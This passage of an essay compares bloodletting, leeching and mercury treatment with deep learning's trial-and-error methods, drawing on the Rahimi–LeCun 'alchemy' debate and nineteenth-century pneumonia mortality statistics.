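# Long-Lived Practices That Seemed to Work, and What They Show About Trusting Trial and Error in Deep Learning

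## The argument from failed practices to deep learning

Bloodletting is the withdrawal of blood from a patient to treat or prevent disease. European physicians practised it for more than two thousand years, from antiquity until the late nineteenth century. Mercury and a number of other treatments were also used for a very long time. Later comparisons found that many of these treatments did nothing for patients or harmed them.

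Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks, mathematical models with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots, translation systems and image recognition depend on it. Its practitioners choose their methods largely by trial and error, without a settled theory of why those methods work. Critics, including some prominent researchers in the field, have therefore compared it with alchemy and the old medicine. The comparison raises the question of whether deep learning's record of success deserves the same distrust.

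### What the physicians believed they saw

The physicians who bled their patients cared about results and thought they were getting them. Guy Patin, a seventeenth-century physician who was briefly dean of the School of Medicine in Paris, wrote that no remedy in the world did so many miracles. According to Cavaillon (2021), in *Once upon a time, inflammation*, Patin had bled his wife twelve times for a pleurisy, his son twenty times for a fever and himself seven times for a cold, which suggests he was sincere. After two millennia of use, bleeding was more popular than ever in the early nineteenth century, as Drakman (2024) points out in *The Open Body Closed*. The use of leeches in Dublin grew 45-fold between 1780 and 1836, and the medical journal *The Lancet*, founded in 1823, was named after the bloodletting knife. Drakman quotes the historian Shigehisa Kuriyama, who saw two problems in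 this history: the traditional popularity of bloodletting and its modern decline. The comparison with deep learning mainly concerns the popularity.

Loyalty to a theory only partly explains why failed practices lasted. The historian David Wootton told the Mail & Guardian that by the late seventeenth century doctors had stopped believing in the four humours, the bodily fluids whose balance was supposed to govern health, but kept using the same therapies. They persuaded themselves that the treatments worked and that only the explanation needed replacing. In *Bad Medicine* (2006), Wootton writes that patients have believed for 2,400 years that doctors did them good, and that they were mistaken for 2,300 of those years.

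Steven Shapin, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought this too simple. Patients also went to physicians for a prognosis and for advice on how to live, and they were often sceptical about cures. So the survival of the profession does not prove that everyone thought its cures worked. This is a fair objection to Wootton, but it does less to explain why bleeding lasted, since Patin and many others plainly did credit it with cures.

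A *success signal* is any observation that someone takes as a sign that a practice works, such as a fever that breaks after a bleeding or a test score that rises after a change to a computer program. A *controlled comparison* tests a practice against its absence, or against an alternative, with everything else kept as equal as possible. Patin could get success signals from his family, but for a controlled comparison he would have needed similar patients with the same complaints whom nobody bled.

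An *explanatory theory* explains why a practice works and lets us predict where it will stop working. For example, an engineer can use aerodynamics to calculate, before an aircraft is flown, the speed below which its wings will no longer hold it up.

### How the makers of neural networks choose their methods

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

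Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in some text, looks at the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, and computes a *loss*, a number that is high when that probability was low. It then adjusts every weight *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss *L*:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

The fraction in brackets is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. The program repeats this procedure, called *gradient descent*, over a huge amount of text, and the final weights are the trained model.

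The formula leaves many choices to the experimenter, including the learning rate, the number of layers, the training data and the variant of gradient descent. A setting that the experimenter chooses before training, like the learning rate, is a *hyperparameter*. No theory determines most of these choices, so experimenters try alternatives and measure the results.

For the measuring they need data that the network has not trained on, because a network can do well on familiar examples by memorising them. A *held-out test set* is data that the makers keep out of training and use only to see how well the model does on new cases. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a score, which different groups use to compare models or methods. One common benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school mathematics problems, and another, HumanEval, asks for 164 short computer programs. The existing method against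 which a new one has to prove itself is the *baseline*. And an *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component of a method to see what that component contributes. (Engineers often stretch the word to cover any small trial run that changes a single thing.)

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes trial and error in practice. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, wrote it after training SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. The team warns that reasoning alone is a poor guide. For instance, training on scientific papers does not make a model stronger and can even hurt a small one, although one might expect it to help. The team's rule was therefore to test every change and to make only one at a time. They started with a baseline that already worked, tried a modification on a small scale, kept it if it helped, and used the result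 as the baseline for the next trial.

Most of the trials on the model's design used a network with 1 billion weights trained on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight processors. The more than one hundred trial runs, together with debugging, used 161,280 processor-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

By 2026, trial and error in deep learning could run without a person. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a program in which an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes, and checks the score. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it if not, and neither the agent nor Karpathy needs to know why an edit helped. The program runs about twelve experiments an hour and a hundred overnight, according to *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the program.

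### The alchemy dispute of 2017

The comparison became famous in December 2017 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had won a prize for an older paper, and Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarizes the complaint as saying that the field relied on more and more tricks that work well but that people understand very poorly.

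Rahimi meant this only partly as an insult. In the text of the speech that Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes, he says "Alchemy worked" and credits alchemists with metallurgy, medicines, textile dyes and glassmaking. But he adds that alchemists also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and that leeches were "a fine way to cure diseases". (Physicians used leeches more than alchemists did, but his point still holds.) He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service, but not for systems that govern health care or take part in public debate.

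Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, the airplane preceded aerodynamics, radio preceded information theory and the computer preceded computer science. LeCun's explanation was that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

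LeCun also complained that the field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although they worked, because there was no mathematical guarantee that their training would settle on a good solution. He compared sticking to methods with a theory, when others do better in practice, to searching for lost car keys under the street light despite knowing that you dropped them elsewhere.

LeCun's list includes only successes, such as the telescope and the steam engine. Bleeding for pleurisy was also adopted without a good theory, and a list that omits such failures cannot show how often unexplained practices turn out to be worthless. The list does show that a method can be sound without a theory, but it is less clear that Rahimi or Recht denied this.

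Their later statements suggest that they did not. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, written six hours after LeCun's post according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi said the problem was one of teaching, not theory. He asked for "simple experiments" and "simple theorems" that would show newcomers how the parts of a system behave. He also granted that the alchemical style speeds up the field. LeCun agreed in part but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, much as no general formula solves the motion of three bodies under gravity.

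*An Addendum to Alchemy* (Rahimi and Recht, 2017) is the clearest statement of what the critics wanted. For Rahimi and Recht, rigor meant better experiments first and mathematics second. They regretted that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks, or trying things until they work, and they wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run. They wanted "because it worked" to be a justification of last resort. They also said they admired batch normalization, a popular technique that, according to them, nobody understood.

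One of Rahimi and Recht's examples is quite close to the medical cases. Gradient descent has an excellent reputation in deep learning, but they argued that practitioners adjust their network designs until gradient descent, or a close relative of it, can train them, and drop the designs that it cannot train. If so, gradient descent does work well on the surviving designs, but partly because people selected them to suit it. A faster training method may then produce a worse model on these designs.

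The following year, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed remedies. Live Science reports that one was to delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, a test known as ablation.

Not every theorist took LeCun's street light analogy as a rebuke. One conceded on the blog Windows on Theory that practical work should not wait for theory, but argued that someone trying to understand the terrain, rather than find keys, does well to start where the light is good. The word "alchemy" has also remained in use. In 2024 the computer scientist Zico Kolter titled his keynote at a NeurIPS workshop *Is this really science? A lukewarm defense of alchemy*.

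### The argument in five steps

Rahimi and Recht wanted better experiments, and they never claimed that deep learning's results were an illusion. The leeches do suggest a stronger argument, though, which one can set out as follows:

1. Physicians kept the old practices on a record of apparent success.
2. That record would have looked much the same had the practices been useless.
3. Deep learning chooses its methods by a similar record.
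4. No explanatory theory makes up for this.
5. So deep learning's record deserves similarly little trust.

Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and a little probability makes it exact. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, a record of success should change one's odds that a practice works like this:

odds after = odds before × P(record | practice works) ÷ P(record | practice is useless)

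P(record | practice works) is the probability of seeing such a record if the practice works. If the record is about as likely when the practice doesn't work, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, so the record barely changes the odds that the practice works, and even a thousand years of such records add very little evidence.

Suppose a physician bleeds a hundred feverish patients and ninety recover. If seventy would have recovered without bleeding, the treatment saved twenty people. If ninety would have, it did nothing, and if ninety-five would have, it killed five. The physician sees ninety recoveries in all three cases. To tell them apart, the physician would need to know the recovery rate of patients who weren't bled, which a physician who bleeds everyone never learns.

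LeCun's examples seem different from the failed practices because failure was easy to see. When a steam engine didn't work, the water stayed in the mine. Engineers could tell a useless engine from a good one by its record, which is why they could do without thermodynamics for as long as they did.

Premise 3 depends on whether deep learning's success signals are more like the pumped-out mine or the ninety recoveries. Hugging Face's procedure seems to count against the premise, because a team that trains the same small network with and without a change gets a score without the change, and the physician had no equivalent figure for patients without the treatment. But a rule in a handbook does not show what a whole field does. Researchers who try things until a benchmark score goes up, the habit Rahimi and Recht complained of, can get a winning score without a fair comparison.

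Premise 4 matters because a good theory could make up for a poor record. Someone who knows why a method works and where it will fail needs fewer past successes to trust it. LeCun granted in 2017 that theory had not caught up with practice, but he disputed what follows from that. His reply therefore challenges the step from the premises to the conclusion more than any single premise.

The conclusion can mean several things, because "deep learning's record" covers different kinds of claims. When a translation system turns a letter into French, a reader of French can check the result, whether or not every ingredient in the training recipe helped. The claim that one ingredient improved the translation is much closer to Patin's claim about the lancet. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model because of its benchmark score is assuming that the model will do about as well on the hospital's own patients.

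## Bloodletting: what physicians saw and what counting showed

### The operation and its visible effects

To bleed a patient, a physician usually tied a band round the upper arm, opened a vein with a lancet and let the blood run into a bowl. Doctors called this venesection or phlebotomy. For smaller or more local bleedings, they used leeches. In the Paris hospitals of the 1820s, a single venesection took 10 to 15 ounces, roughly 350 millilitres, which is less than a blood donor gives today. But patients were rarely bled only once. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a British review of one Paris series of pneumonia cases, lists 34 patients bled twice, 16 three times, 12 four times and one seven times.

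Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, reanalysed old case records from two Paris hospitals and one in Boston. The pneumonia patients who survived had lost an average of 830 millilitres of the roughly five litres of blood in an adult, and one had lost almost 2.3 litres. George Washington lost about 2.4 litres in his last illness and Mozart 1.8 litres.

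Physicians bled patients for fevers, pneumonia, pleurisy, rheumatism and much else. Distillations' *Medicinal Leeches and Where to Find Them* (2020) recounts that by the early nineteenth century a popular manual of home medicine recommended leeches for toothache, haemorrhoids and pregnancy. Pneumonia was common, often fatal and fairly easy to recognise. It therefore matters most for judging bloodletting, and most of the later counting concerns it.

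Bleeding often had impressive visible effects. *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* (Warner, 1980) reports that in the fever epidemic that reached Edinburgh in 1817, bleeding slowed the pulse, lowered the temperature, calmed the delirium and let the patient sleep. *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* describes a heart patient with a swollen face and bloodshot eyes who could breathe only when upright. Shortly after a full bleeding, he lay "extended composedly on his bed". According to the essay, bleeding had a long reputation in lung disease because it immediately and visibly relieved one of the most urgent symptoms.

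These effects were probably real. Losing blood lowers the pressure in the veins, which can help someone with a failing heart breathe, and a patient close to fainting lies still. Even Józef Dietl, a physician in Vienna who campaigned against bleeding, said it incontestably eased the breathing of pneumonia patients, but added that the relief did not last (*Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia*, 1853).

Relief after a bleeding is easy to mistake for a cure. In pneumonia, part of the lung fills with solid matter, which a physician can detect by tapping the chest or listening to it. John Hughes Bennett, an Edinburgh professor and the best-known British opponent of bleeding, pointed out that the pain and breathlessness usually subside between the fourth and the eighth day anyway. A bleeding on one of those days "appeared to act like a charm", he wrote in *On the Restorative Treatment of Pneumonia* (1869).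 His example was a Dr Sieveking, who took six ounces of blood from a young man with pneumonia in both lungs and taught his students that this had "knocked down" the disease, although by his own description the lungs were still solid.

Physicians bled patients again when they failed to improve, and eventually one of the bleedings came just before a recovery. The *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* records a Dr Burwell's claim that the value of bleeding in his cases was "proved by its success". He said that when the first bleeding failed, a second or third, later in the disease, brought immediate convalescence. A colleague objected to bleeding so late, when the lung was already solid and the patient needed strength. Burwell replied that the result showed the bleeding was necessary.

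Physicians could also explain a death without blaming bloodletting itself. In *Philadelphia County Medical Society*, a physician recalls predicting that a patient would die, because the patient had been "timidly bled by one unused to venesection".

Physicians also faced social pressure to bleed. Perkins, a Texas doctor, recalled in *Blood-Letting in Pneumonia* (1896) that forty years earlier a physician who lost a pneumonia patient without bleeding him would have "aroused the neighborhood" and endangered his prospects. A doctor who bled the patient and lost him ran no such risk. Even a sceptical physician therefore had a reason to bleed patients, and few were left unbled for comparison.

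### Benjamin Rush and the yellow fever of 1793

Yellow fever broke out in Philadelphia in the late summer of 1793. It killed perhaps five thousand people, and more than a third of the inhabitants fled. Benjamin Rush, the city's most prominent physician, stayed and treated the sick. He first relied on strong purges of calomel, a mercury compound, and jalap, a plant root. In a letter of 10 September, quoted in Duke University Libraries' *Malignant Fever*, he wrote that he had "found bleeding very useful since the weather has become ...".

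Rush described the full treatment in a letter to a colleague in New York on 3 October, and a Hartford newspaper printed the letter as *An Account of the Origin, Symptoms and Treatment of the Epidemic Fever*. He now thought bleeding necessary in nineteen cases out of twenty. At first, 10 or 12 ounces had been enough to "subdue the pulse". As the season advanced, he went up to 60, 70 and even 80 ounces, presumably over several bleedings. Eighty ounces is about 2.3 litres, or nearly half of an adult's blood. He wrote that the patients who bled most recovered fastest, and that he had never seen "the least inconvenience" follow.

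Rush believed that he had saved more than ninety-nine in a hundred of his patients with these remedies until he fell ill himself. He admitted that a number had died since. He attributed the deaths during his illness to the lack of a well-timed bleeding and purging. He blamed the later ones on his own weakness, which kept him from attending punctually, and on the growing contagion in the city, the shortage of people to do the bleeding, and careless nurses. Rush may have been right about some of these causes. But he blamed none of the deaths on the treatment, and by that reasoning even a harmful treatment would never appear to have killed anyone.

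The letter also suggests why so many of Rush's patients may have recovered. Other Philadelphia physicians believed the city had two fevers that autumn, one malignant and the other a common, mild fever of the season. Rush thought this as absurd as two suns in the sky, and he treated every case as yellow fever. He had even felt the pulses of many apparently healthy people and found signs of the contagion in all but two. If his colleagues were right, a good share of his recovered patients had never been in much danger.

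A few years later, the journalist William Cobbett, writing as Peter Porcupine, made the best-known attack on Rush. He used the bills of mortality, the published lists of the city's dead, to argue that deaths had gone up after Rush's cure came into use. Brewminate's *Dr. Benjamin Rush* quotes him accusing Rush and his followers of having "slain thousands". Rush sued for libel, seeking $5,000 in damages, and won. Cobbett continued his attacks from New York in a periodical mockingly titled *The rush-light* (1800).

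Cobbett's evidence was better than Rush's, because the bills of mortality included patients whom Rush left out when he relied on memory. But the bills could not show whether bloodletting helped or harmed patients. Deaths in a growing epidemic rise for weeks whatever doctors do, and a list of burials does not separate Rush's patients from those who saw another doctor or none. Cobbett needed a controlled comparison, and nobody had made one.

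At first, many other physicians in the city condemned Rush's heavy bleeding. Rush claimed that within weeks its success had forced most of them to adopt it, though they still bled sparingly. Many American doctors later took up his method. Oliver Wendell Holmes, a severe critic of Rush, said in 1860 that Rush had taught thousands of students and had done more than anyone else to set the direction of American medicine.

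### Broussais and the leeches

In Paris, François Joseph Victor Broussais, chief physician of the military hospital of Val-de-Grâce, justified bleeding with a new doctrine that all fevers came from inflamed organs. He treated patients by putting leeches on the skin over the inflamed organ, so a patient with suspected pneumonia might have a chest covered with them. Distillations reports that each new patient at Val-de-Grâce got thirty leeches, whatever the diagnosis.

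In 1833 alone, France imported 42 million leeches for medical use (Morabia, 2004, *Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis and the evaluation of bloodletting*), more than one for every inhabitant. *Distillations* gives 33 million for a single year at the height of the craze. Leeches had some advantages over the lancet, as they frightened patients less and could reach places like the inside of the nose. Demand emptied ponds of leeches in several countries, and farmers drove cows and donkeys into their marshes to feed the leeches.

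When cholera reached Europe in the 1830s, Broussais recommended leeches for that too, and their use peaked. They did nothing to stop the disease, and leeching then began a long decline. The import figures are good evidence of what French doctors and patients believed, but they don't show whether anyone got better.

### Early attempts at a fair test

The idea of comparing patients who were bled with patients who were not was much older than Broussais. In the seventeenth century the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont, who opposed bleeding, proposed dividing fever patients at random and treating one group with bleeding and the other without. Brabin found no record that anyone took up the proposal.

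Doctors began to count the results of treatment in the eighteenth century, especially in the British army and navy. John Millar published a table in 1783 in which Peruvian bark, the source of quinine, did better against fevers than bleeding and purging. But Tröhler (2010), in *The introduction of numerical methods to assess the effects of medical interventions*, also describes a count that favoured bleeding. In 1806 a physician called Sutton compared no bleeding, moderate bleeding and copious bleeding for the same disease in the same hospital, and the results looked better the more the doctors bled. Sutton's book launched a revival of bloodletting in Britain.

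A comparison can also mislead if both treatments do harm. Between 1828 and 1830 the American navy compared bleeding with mercury for yellow fever on ships in the West Indies and the Gulf of Mexico. *Practical Remarks on Blood-Letting* reports that bleeding did far better. That could mean that bleeding helped, or that mercury did more harm. A group of sailors given neither treatment would have shown which.

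The best early test, as reported, came from Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British military surgeon who had served in the Peninsular War against Napoleon. At the end of his 1816 Edinburgh thesis, he described how three surgeons had taken 366 sick soldiers in turn, so that each treated a third of them. All the soldiers received the same care and comforts as far as possible. Hamilton and a Mr Anderson never bled their patients, while the third surgeon did.

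Each surgeon treated a third of the 366 soldiers, or 122 men. Anderson lost two of his patients (1.6 per cent) and Hamilton lost four (3.3 per cent). The surgeon who bled lost 35 (28.7 per cent). Together, the two unbled groups had 6 deaths among 244 men, or 2.5 per cent, so the death rate with bleeding was almost twelve times as high. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The surgeons also took the soldiers in turn, so none of them could pick the men who looked likely to recover.

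The trial may never have happened. Hamilton's biographer, Lisa Rosner, judged it "almost certainly a fabrication". Hamilton's diaries are very detailed and do not mention it, and he was not entirely reliable, having let down his creditors and several women. Defenders of the report answer that he was nonetheless close to obsessive in his work. He recorded the name, age, disease, diet and treatment of every patient, and the army publicly commended his hospital administration. They add that even an invented trial would be remarkable, because Hamilton must have thought that this design would impress his examiners.

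The story's absence from the diaries seems hard to explain if it is true, and the story is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Even if it is true, only one surgeon bled patients, so we cannot use the figures to separate the effect of bleeding from that of anything else he did differently. The account also had little chance of changing practice, since it was a single paragraph in a student's Latin thesis.

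### Louis's seventy-seven patients

Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis doubted Broussais's doctrine and had the case records to test it, from years of observing patients and dissecting the dead at the Charité hospital in Paris. He picked 77 patients who had the same well-defined form of pneumonia and had been in perfect health before they fell ill. He published the results in 1828 and expanded them into a book in 1835.

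All 77 patients had been bled, so Louis compared early bleeding with late bleeding instead of bleeding with no bleeding. If bleeding worked, patients who were bled sooner should do better. Morabia recounts that Louis put the 41 patients first bled in the first four days of the illness into one group, and the 36 first bled between the fifth and the ninth day into the other.

The illness was three days shorter on average in the early group, but 18 of the 41 patients died (44 per cent), compared with 9 of the 36 in the late group (25 per cent). Louis called this "startling and apparently absurd". Morabia calculated a *p*-value of 0.07, which means that if the timing made no difference, a gap in death rates at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a hundred.

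Louis looked for other explanations. The average ages of the groups were close, 41 and 38 years, but the group bled on the first day had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, and he thought this must have raised its number of deaths. He also recognized that the late group might have been past the worst of the illness when the bleeding began, so he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference.

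That check does not remove the problem. A patient first bled on the eighth day had already survived a week of pneumonia, and anyone who died on the fifth day without being bled could not appear in the late group. This lowers the late group's death rate. It also makes the illness look longer in that group, because nobody in it can have recovered before their first bleeding. Both of Louis's findings could therefore arise even if bleeding had no effect.

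The famous numbers are strong evidence against the belief of Broussais's followers that early bleeding saves lives. But they can't be used to estimate what bleeding did to pneumonia patients. Bleeding at any stage could still have been a little better or a little worse than leaving the patient alone.

Louis concluded from his figures that the usefulness of bleeding had "narrow limits", but he still recommended it for severe inflammations of important organs. He also preferred the lancet to the leech, though he offered no figures for that. His lasting contribution was his insistence on controlled comparisons. He imagined an epidemic in which doctors would take five hundred patients "indiscriminately" for one treatment and five hundred for another.

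### Vienna, Edinburgh, Stockholm and Leipzig

Within twenty years of Louis's first paper, physicians in at least seven countries published death rates for pneumonia, and some of them had patients who were not bled. Dietl's book *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung* (1849), on bloodletting in pneumonia, caused the greatest stir. According to Brabin, 17 of Dietl's 85 bled patients died (20 per cent), compared with 36 of the 295 who were not bled (12.2 per cent). The unbled group included patients treated by diet alone, of whom about one in 13½ died (7 per cent), and patients given drugs, whose death rate must therefore have been higher. Critics complained that Dietl said too little about the patients who died to allow a proper comparison.

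Dietl followed this with a larger series without any bleeding. From 1847 to 1850 the hospital treated 750 pneumonia patients with little more than gum-water or barley drinks, sometimes with opium or a cough remedy. Sixty-nine (9.2 per cent) died, all of whom had some other illness or complication. Dietl conceded that patients' breathlessness was almost intolerable without bleeding, but he thought their quick convalescence more than made up for it.

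Bennett gave his Edinburgh patients rest, beef tea, milk and some wine, then beefsteak as soon as they could eat it. By 1869 he had treated 153 people with acute pneumonia this way and lost five, or about 3 per cent. He said that one in three had normally died when all physicians bled their patients.

Part of that gap comes from the choice of patients. Bennett counted only people whose first illness was pneumonia, and left out those who caught it while weakened by tuberculosis, injury or another disease. His discussion of a Dr Borland in Boston shows how much this matters. Borland had treated 90 pneumonia patients, most of them by Bennett's method, and 12 had died. Bennett excluded nine of those deaths, for reasons such as tuberculosis, typhoid or arriving too late for treatment, which lowered the death rate from 13 per cent to less than 4. The older Edinburgh figures probably include many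 patients whom Bennett would have excluded.

Other hospitals found much smaller differences. Magnus Huss in Stockholm had by far the largest numbers, with over a thousand patients in each group, and the death rates with and without bleeding were almost the same. In Leipzig, bled patients died less often. Wunderlich, in *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), left out the patients who arrived dying and found that 3 of 47 bled patients had died, compared with 13 of 76 who had lost no blood. In 10 of the 18 patients he bled in the first two days, the disease stopped at once.

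| Where | Deaths with bleeding | Deaths without bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese army, Lesassier Hamilton (disputed) | 35 of 122 (28.7%) | 6 of 244 (2.5%) |
| Vienna, Dietl | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |
| Edinburgh, Bennett, to 1863 | 222 of 648 (34.3%) | 3 of 115 (2.6%) |
| Stockholm, Huss | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%) | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%) |
| Leipzig, Wunderlich | 3 of 47 (6.4%) | 13 of 76 (17.1%) |

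The first row concerns soldiers with camp fever and the others concern pneumonia. The Leipzig result is probably the easiest to explain. A physician who is free to choose will bleed the sturdy patients and spare the frail ones, so the bled patients can do better even if the bleeding harms them. The Edinburgh figures were biased against bleeding, because Bennett compared his own selected patients with those treated at the same infirmary in an earlier decade. Probably not all 648 of the earlier patients lost much blood, either, because bleeding in Edinburgh had been falling since the early 1830s.

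Brabin pooled 25 pneumonia series from the period, not including Wunderlich's. With bleeding, 527 of 2,648 patients died, or 19.9 per cent. Without it, 447 of 3,486 died, or 12.8 per cent. The risk of death was 1.55 times as high with bleeding. But most of the unbled patients were treated later, after bleeding had gone out of fashion, and much else in the hospitals may have changed by then. Among bled patients alone, death rates ranged from 7 per cent in Zurich to 61 per cent in one group of complicated cases in Paris, so the death rate depended much more on the patients and the hospital than on whether the doctors bled.

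Brabin also raises the possibility that a moderate bleeding early in the disease might have slowed the infection by removing iron, which bacteria need, while large and repeated bleedings weakened the patient. Taking two litres of blood removes almost 900 milligrams of iron, about a quarter of the total in an average man's body. This is speculative and would be hard to test now that antibiotics exist. No one has run a randomised trial of bleeding in pneumonia.

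The fairest reading of these counts is that heavy bleeding killed some pneumonia patients and moderate bleeding made little difference. They don't support physicians' belief that bleeding was a powerful treatment. Twelve per cent of Dietl's unbled patients died, so a doctor who bled everyone would have seen about seven in eight recover even if bleeding had no effect.

### Diseases that had changed their type

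By the 1850s most physicians in Edinburgh had nearly stopped bleeding patients, though most still believed in the practice. One called it "one of the grandest agents in the practice of medicine." They needed an explanation that would justify both their teachers' use of bloodletting and their own move away from it, and William Pulteney Alison, the elder statesman of Edinburgh medicine, provided one.

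According to Warner, physicians of the time divided inflammatory diseases into *sthenic* ones, with a hard, fast pulse and high fever, and *asthenic* ones, in which the patient was weak from the start. They prescribed bleeding for sthenic diseases and food and alcohol for asthenic ones. Alison argued that since the early 1830s all inflammatory diseases had changed from the sthenic to the asthenic type. On this view, doctors had been right to bleed patients before the change and were right to stop after it.

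Alison gave three reasons. Epidemic fevers had changed in this way around 1831, so pneumonia might have done the same. His experience at the bedside had gradually convinced him that inflammations were weaker than they used to be. And homeopaths, who did not bleed, were having unexpected success with pneumonia, which he took as a sign that the disease had become milder.

Other physicians instead thought the patients had changed. One blamed tobacco, including the smoke wives breathed in from their husbands' pipes. Another blamed town life, tea and coffee, railway travel, and mental rather than physical work.

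The theory had a real basis. The fever that struck Edinburgh in 1817 and again in 1826 was relapsing fever, which began violently. Physicians bled patients with it until they fainted, usually after losing 20 to 24 ounces of blood. The epidemic of 1831 was typhus. When physicians tried the same treatment, patients fainted after losing two or three ounces, and the physicians gave it up. They thought these two separate diseases were forms of the same fever.

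Alison's argument also contains a sound objection to Bennett. If patients in the 1850s differed from patients in the 1820s, comparing their death rates does not show what bleeding did. Any comparison with the past has this weakness. Comparing bled and unbled patients from the same wards in the same years would avoid it, but almost none of the pneumonia series that Brabin collected included such a comparison.

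Alison misinterpreted the homeopaths' results. Their patients recovered without bleeding, which is what one would expect if bleeding had never been necessary, but he took this as proof that the disease had changed. By that reasoning, no recovery without bleeding could ever be evidence against bleeding. Warner thinks physicians accepted the theory less for its evidence than because it protected the profession's standing. Bennett drew the conclusion they wanted to avoid, that if inflammation had not changed and the new practice was right, the former bleedings must have been "inert or injurious".

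Being an outsider helped Bennett. He was younger than his opponents, had not practised in the years of heavy bleeding, and had spent four years studying in France and Germany. But his main argument against bloodletting came from his own theory about "molecules" in the blood that fed new tissue, which nobody holds today. He used his hospital statistics to support a conclusion he had already drawn from that theory.

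### Osler and the uses that remain

Bleeding for pneumonia outlived this controversy by decades. William Osler, one of the most respected physicians of his time, recommended a moderate bleeding of about 500 millilitres in the 1892 first edition of his textbook. According to Brabin, the advice stayed in the book until 1947. By then it rested on a narrower claim, that bleeding reduces the pressure in the veins when the heart fails during pneumonia. Bennett himself had allowed six to eight ounces in extreme cases, to relieve the heart and lungs. Both men were defending the effect seen all along in breathless patients, and neither promised that bleeding would cure the infection.

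A few uses of bloodletting are still standard medicine. In haemochromatosis, the body stores too much iron, and doctors regularly remove blood to reduce it. In polycythaemia vera, the bone marrow makes too many red cells, which thicken the blood and can cause clots, and removing blood lowers the red cell count. In both diseases, doctors can measure the excess with a blood test before treatment and check afterwards whether the treatment has reduced it.

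Leeches are also back in medical use. A surgeon who reattaches a finger or an ear can often join the arteries but not all the tiny veins, so blood pools in the part and may kill it. Leeches drain the blood, and their saliva contains hirudin, which prevents clotting. In 1985 an American surgeon, Joseph Upton, used them to save the reattached ear of a five-year-old bitten by a dog. The US Food and Drug Administration approved leeches for reconstructive and plastic surgery in 2004, according to Distillations. This use doesn't vindicate Broussais's practice of putting thirty leeches on patients with typhus and dysentery.

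### What ended the practice

The dates suggest that counting did not begin the decline of bloodletting, though Brabin credits the death rates with encouraging it in the middle of the century. Morabia finds Louis's influence hard to assess because Broussais's theories had already lost support by the time Louis's book appeared in 1835. In Edinburgh, bleeding for fever collapsed in 1831, when patients began to faint after losing the first few ounces of blood. Dietl's hospital had stopped bleeding its pneumonia patients by 1844, five years before his book came out.

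In two of these places, doctors responded to failures they could see without counting. Leeches did not work against cholera, and the Edinburgh typhus patients collapsed in front of their physicians. Failures this obvious could end a habit that had survived centuries of ambiguous cases. But they did not refute the belief behind it, and for another twenty years Edinburgh physicians defended bloodletting in principle, though they no longer practiced it.

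Bleeding had also gone out of fashion before and come back. Edinburgh doctors rarely bled for fever in the first years of the nineteenth century, then resumed the practice on a huge scale in 1817. The counts may have mattered most in preventing another return. In the 1860s a Dr Richardson tried to restore bleeding for a list of conditions and asked whether doctors could have been so wrong for twenty centuries. Bennett answered that the opinions of the ancients and a few successful cases were no longer enough. Anyone who wanted to bring back bleeding for typhus, he wrote, should show how it would reduce deaths.

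## Mercury: treating diseases that subside by themselves

European physicians treated syphilis with mercury for more than four hundred years. For much of that time they also gave the mercury compound calomel as a purge for many other illnesses, and parents gave it to teething babies until the 1950s. Mercury is poisonous and made many of these patients visibly ill. Its effect on syphilis was even harder to judge than the effect of bloodletting on pneumonia, because syphilis sores heal by themselves and the disease's worst damage comes decades later. Pneumonia patients recovered or died within weeks, so hospitals could at least count the deaths.

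### Syphilis and its healing sores

Syphilis is a bacterial infection that spreads mainly through sex. It first spread widely in Europe in the 1490s. A few weeks after infection, a painless sore called a chancre appears where the bacteria entered, then heals without treatment. A rash follows, often with fever and sores in the mouth. This secondary stage also passes without treatment, though it may return. The disease then becomes latent, causing no symptoms, and in most patients it stays latent for life. In the others, it reappears years later, causing destructive swellings in the skin and bones or damaging the brain and spinal cord or the aorta, the main artery from the heart.

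A doctor who gave mercury for a chancre saw it heal. If a rash broke out later, the doctor gave more mercury, and the rash went away too. Ayres (1902), in *The Treatment of Syphilis*, held that the disease could not be eradicated without a full dose given constantly for about three years. But the visible signs usually disappear within that time anyway, so most patients who persevered would have seemed cured. If a patient relapsed, the doctor could say that treatment had stopped too early.

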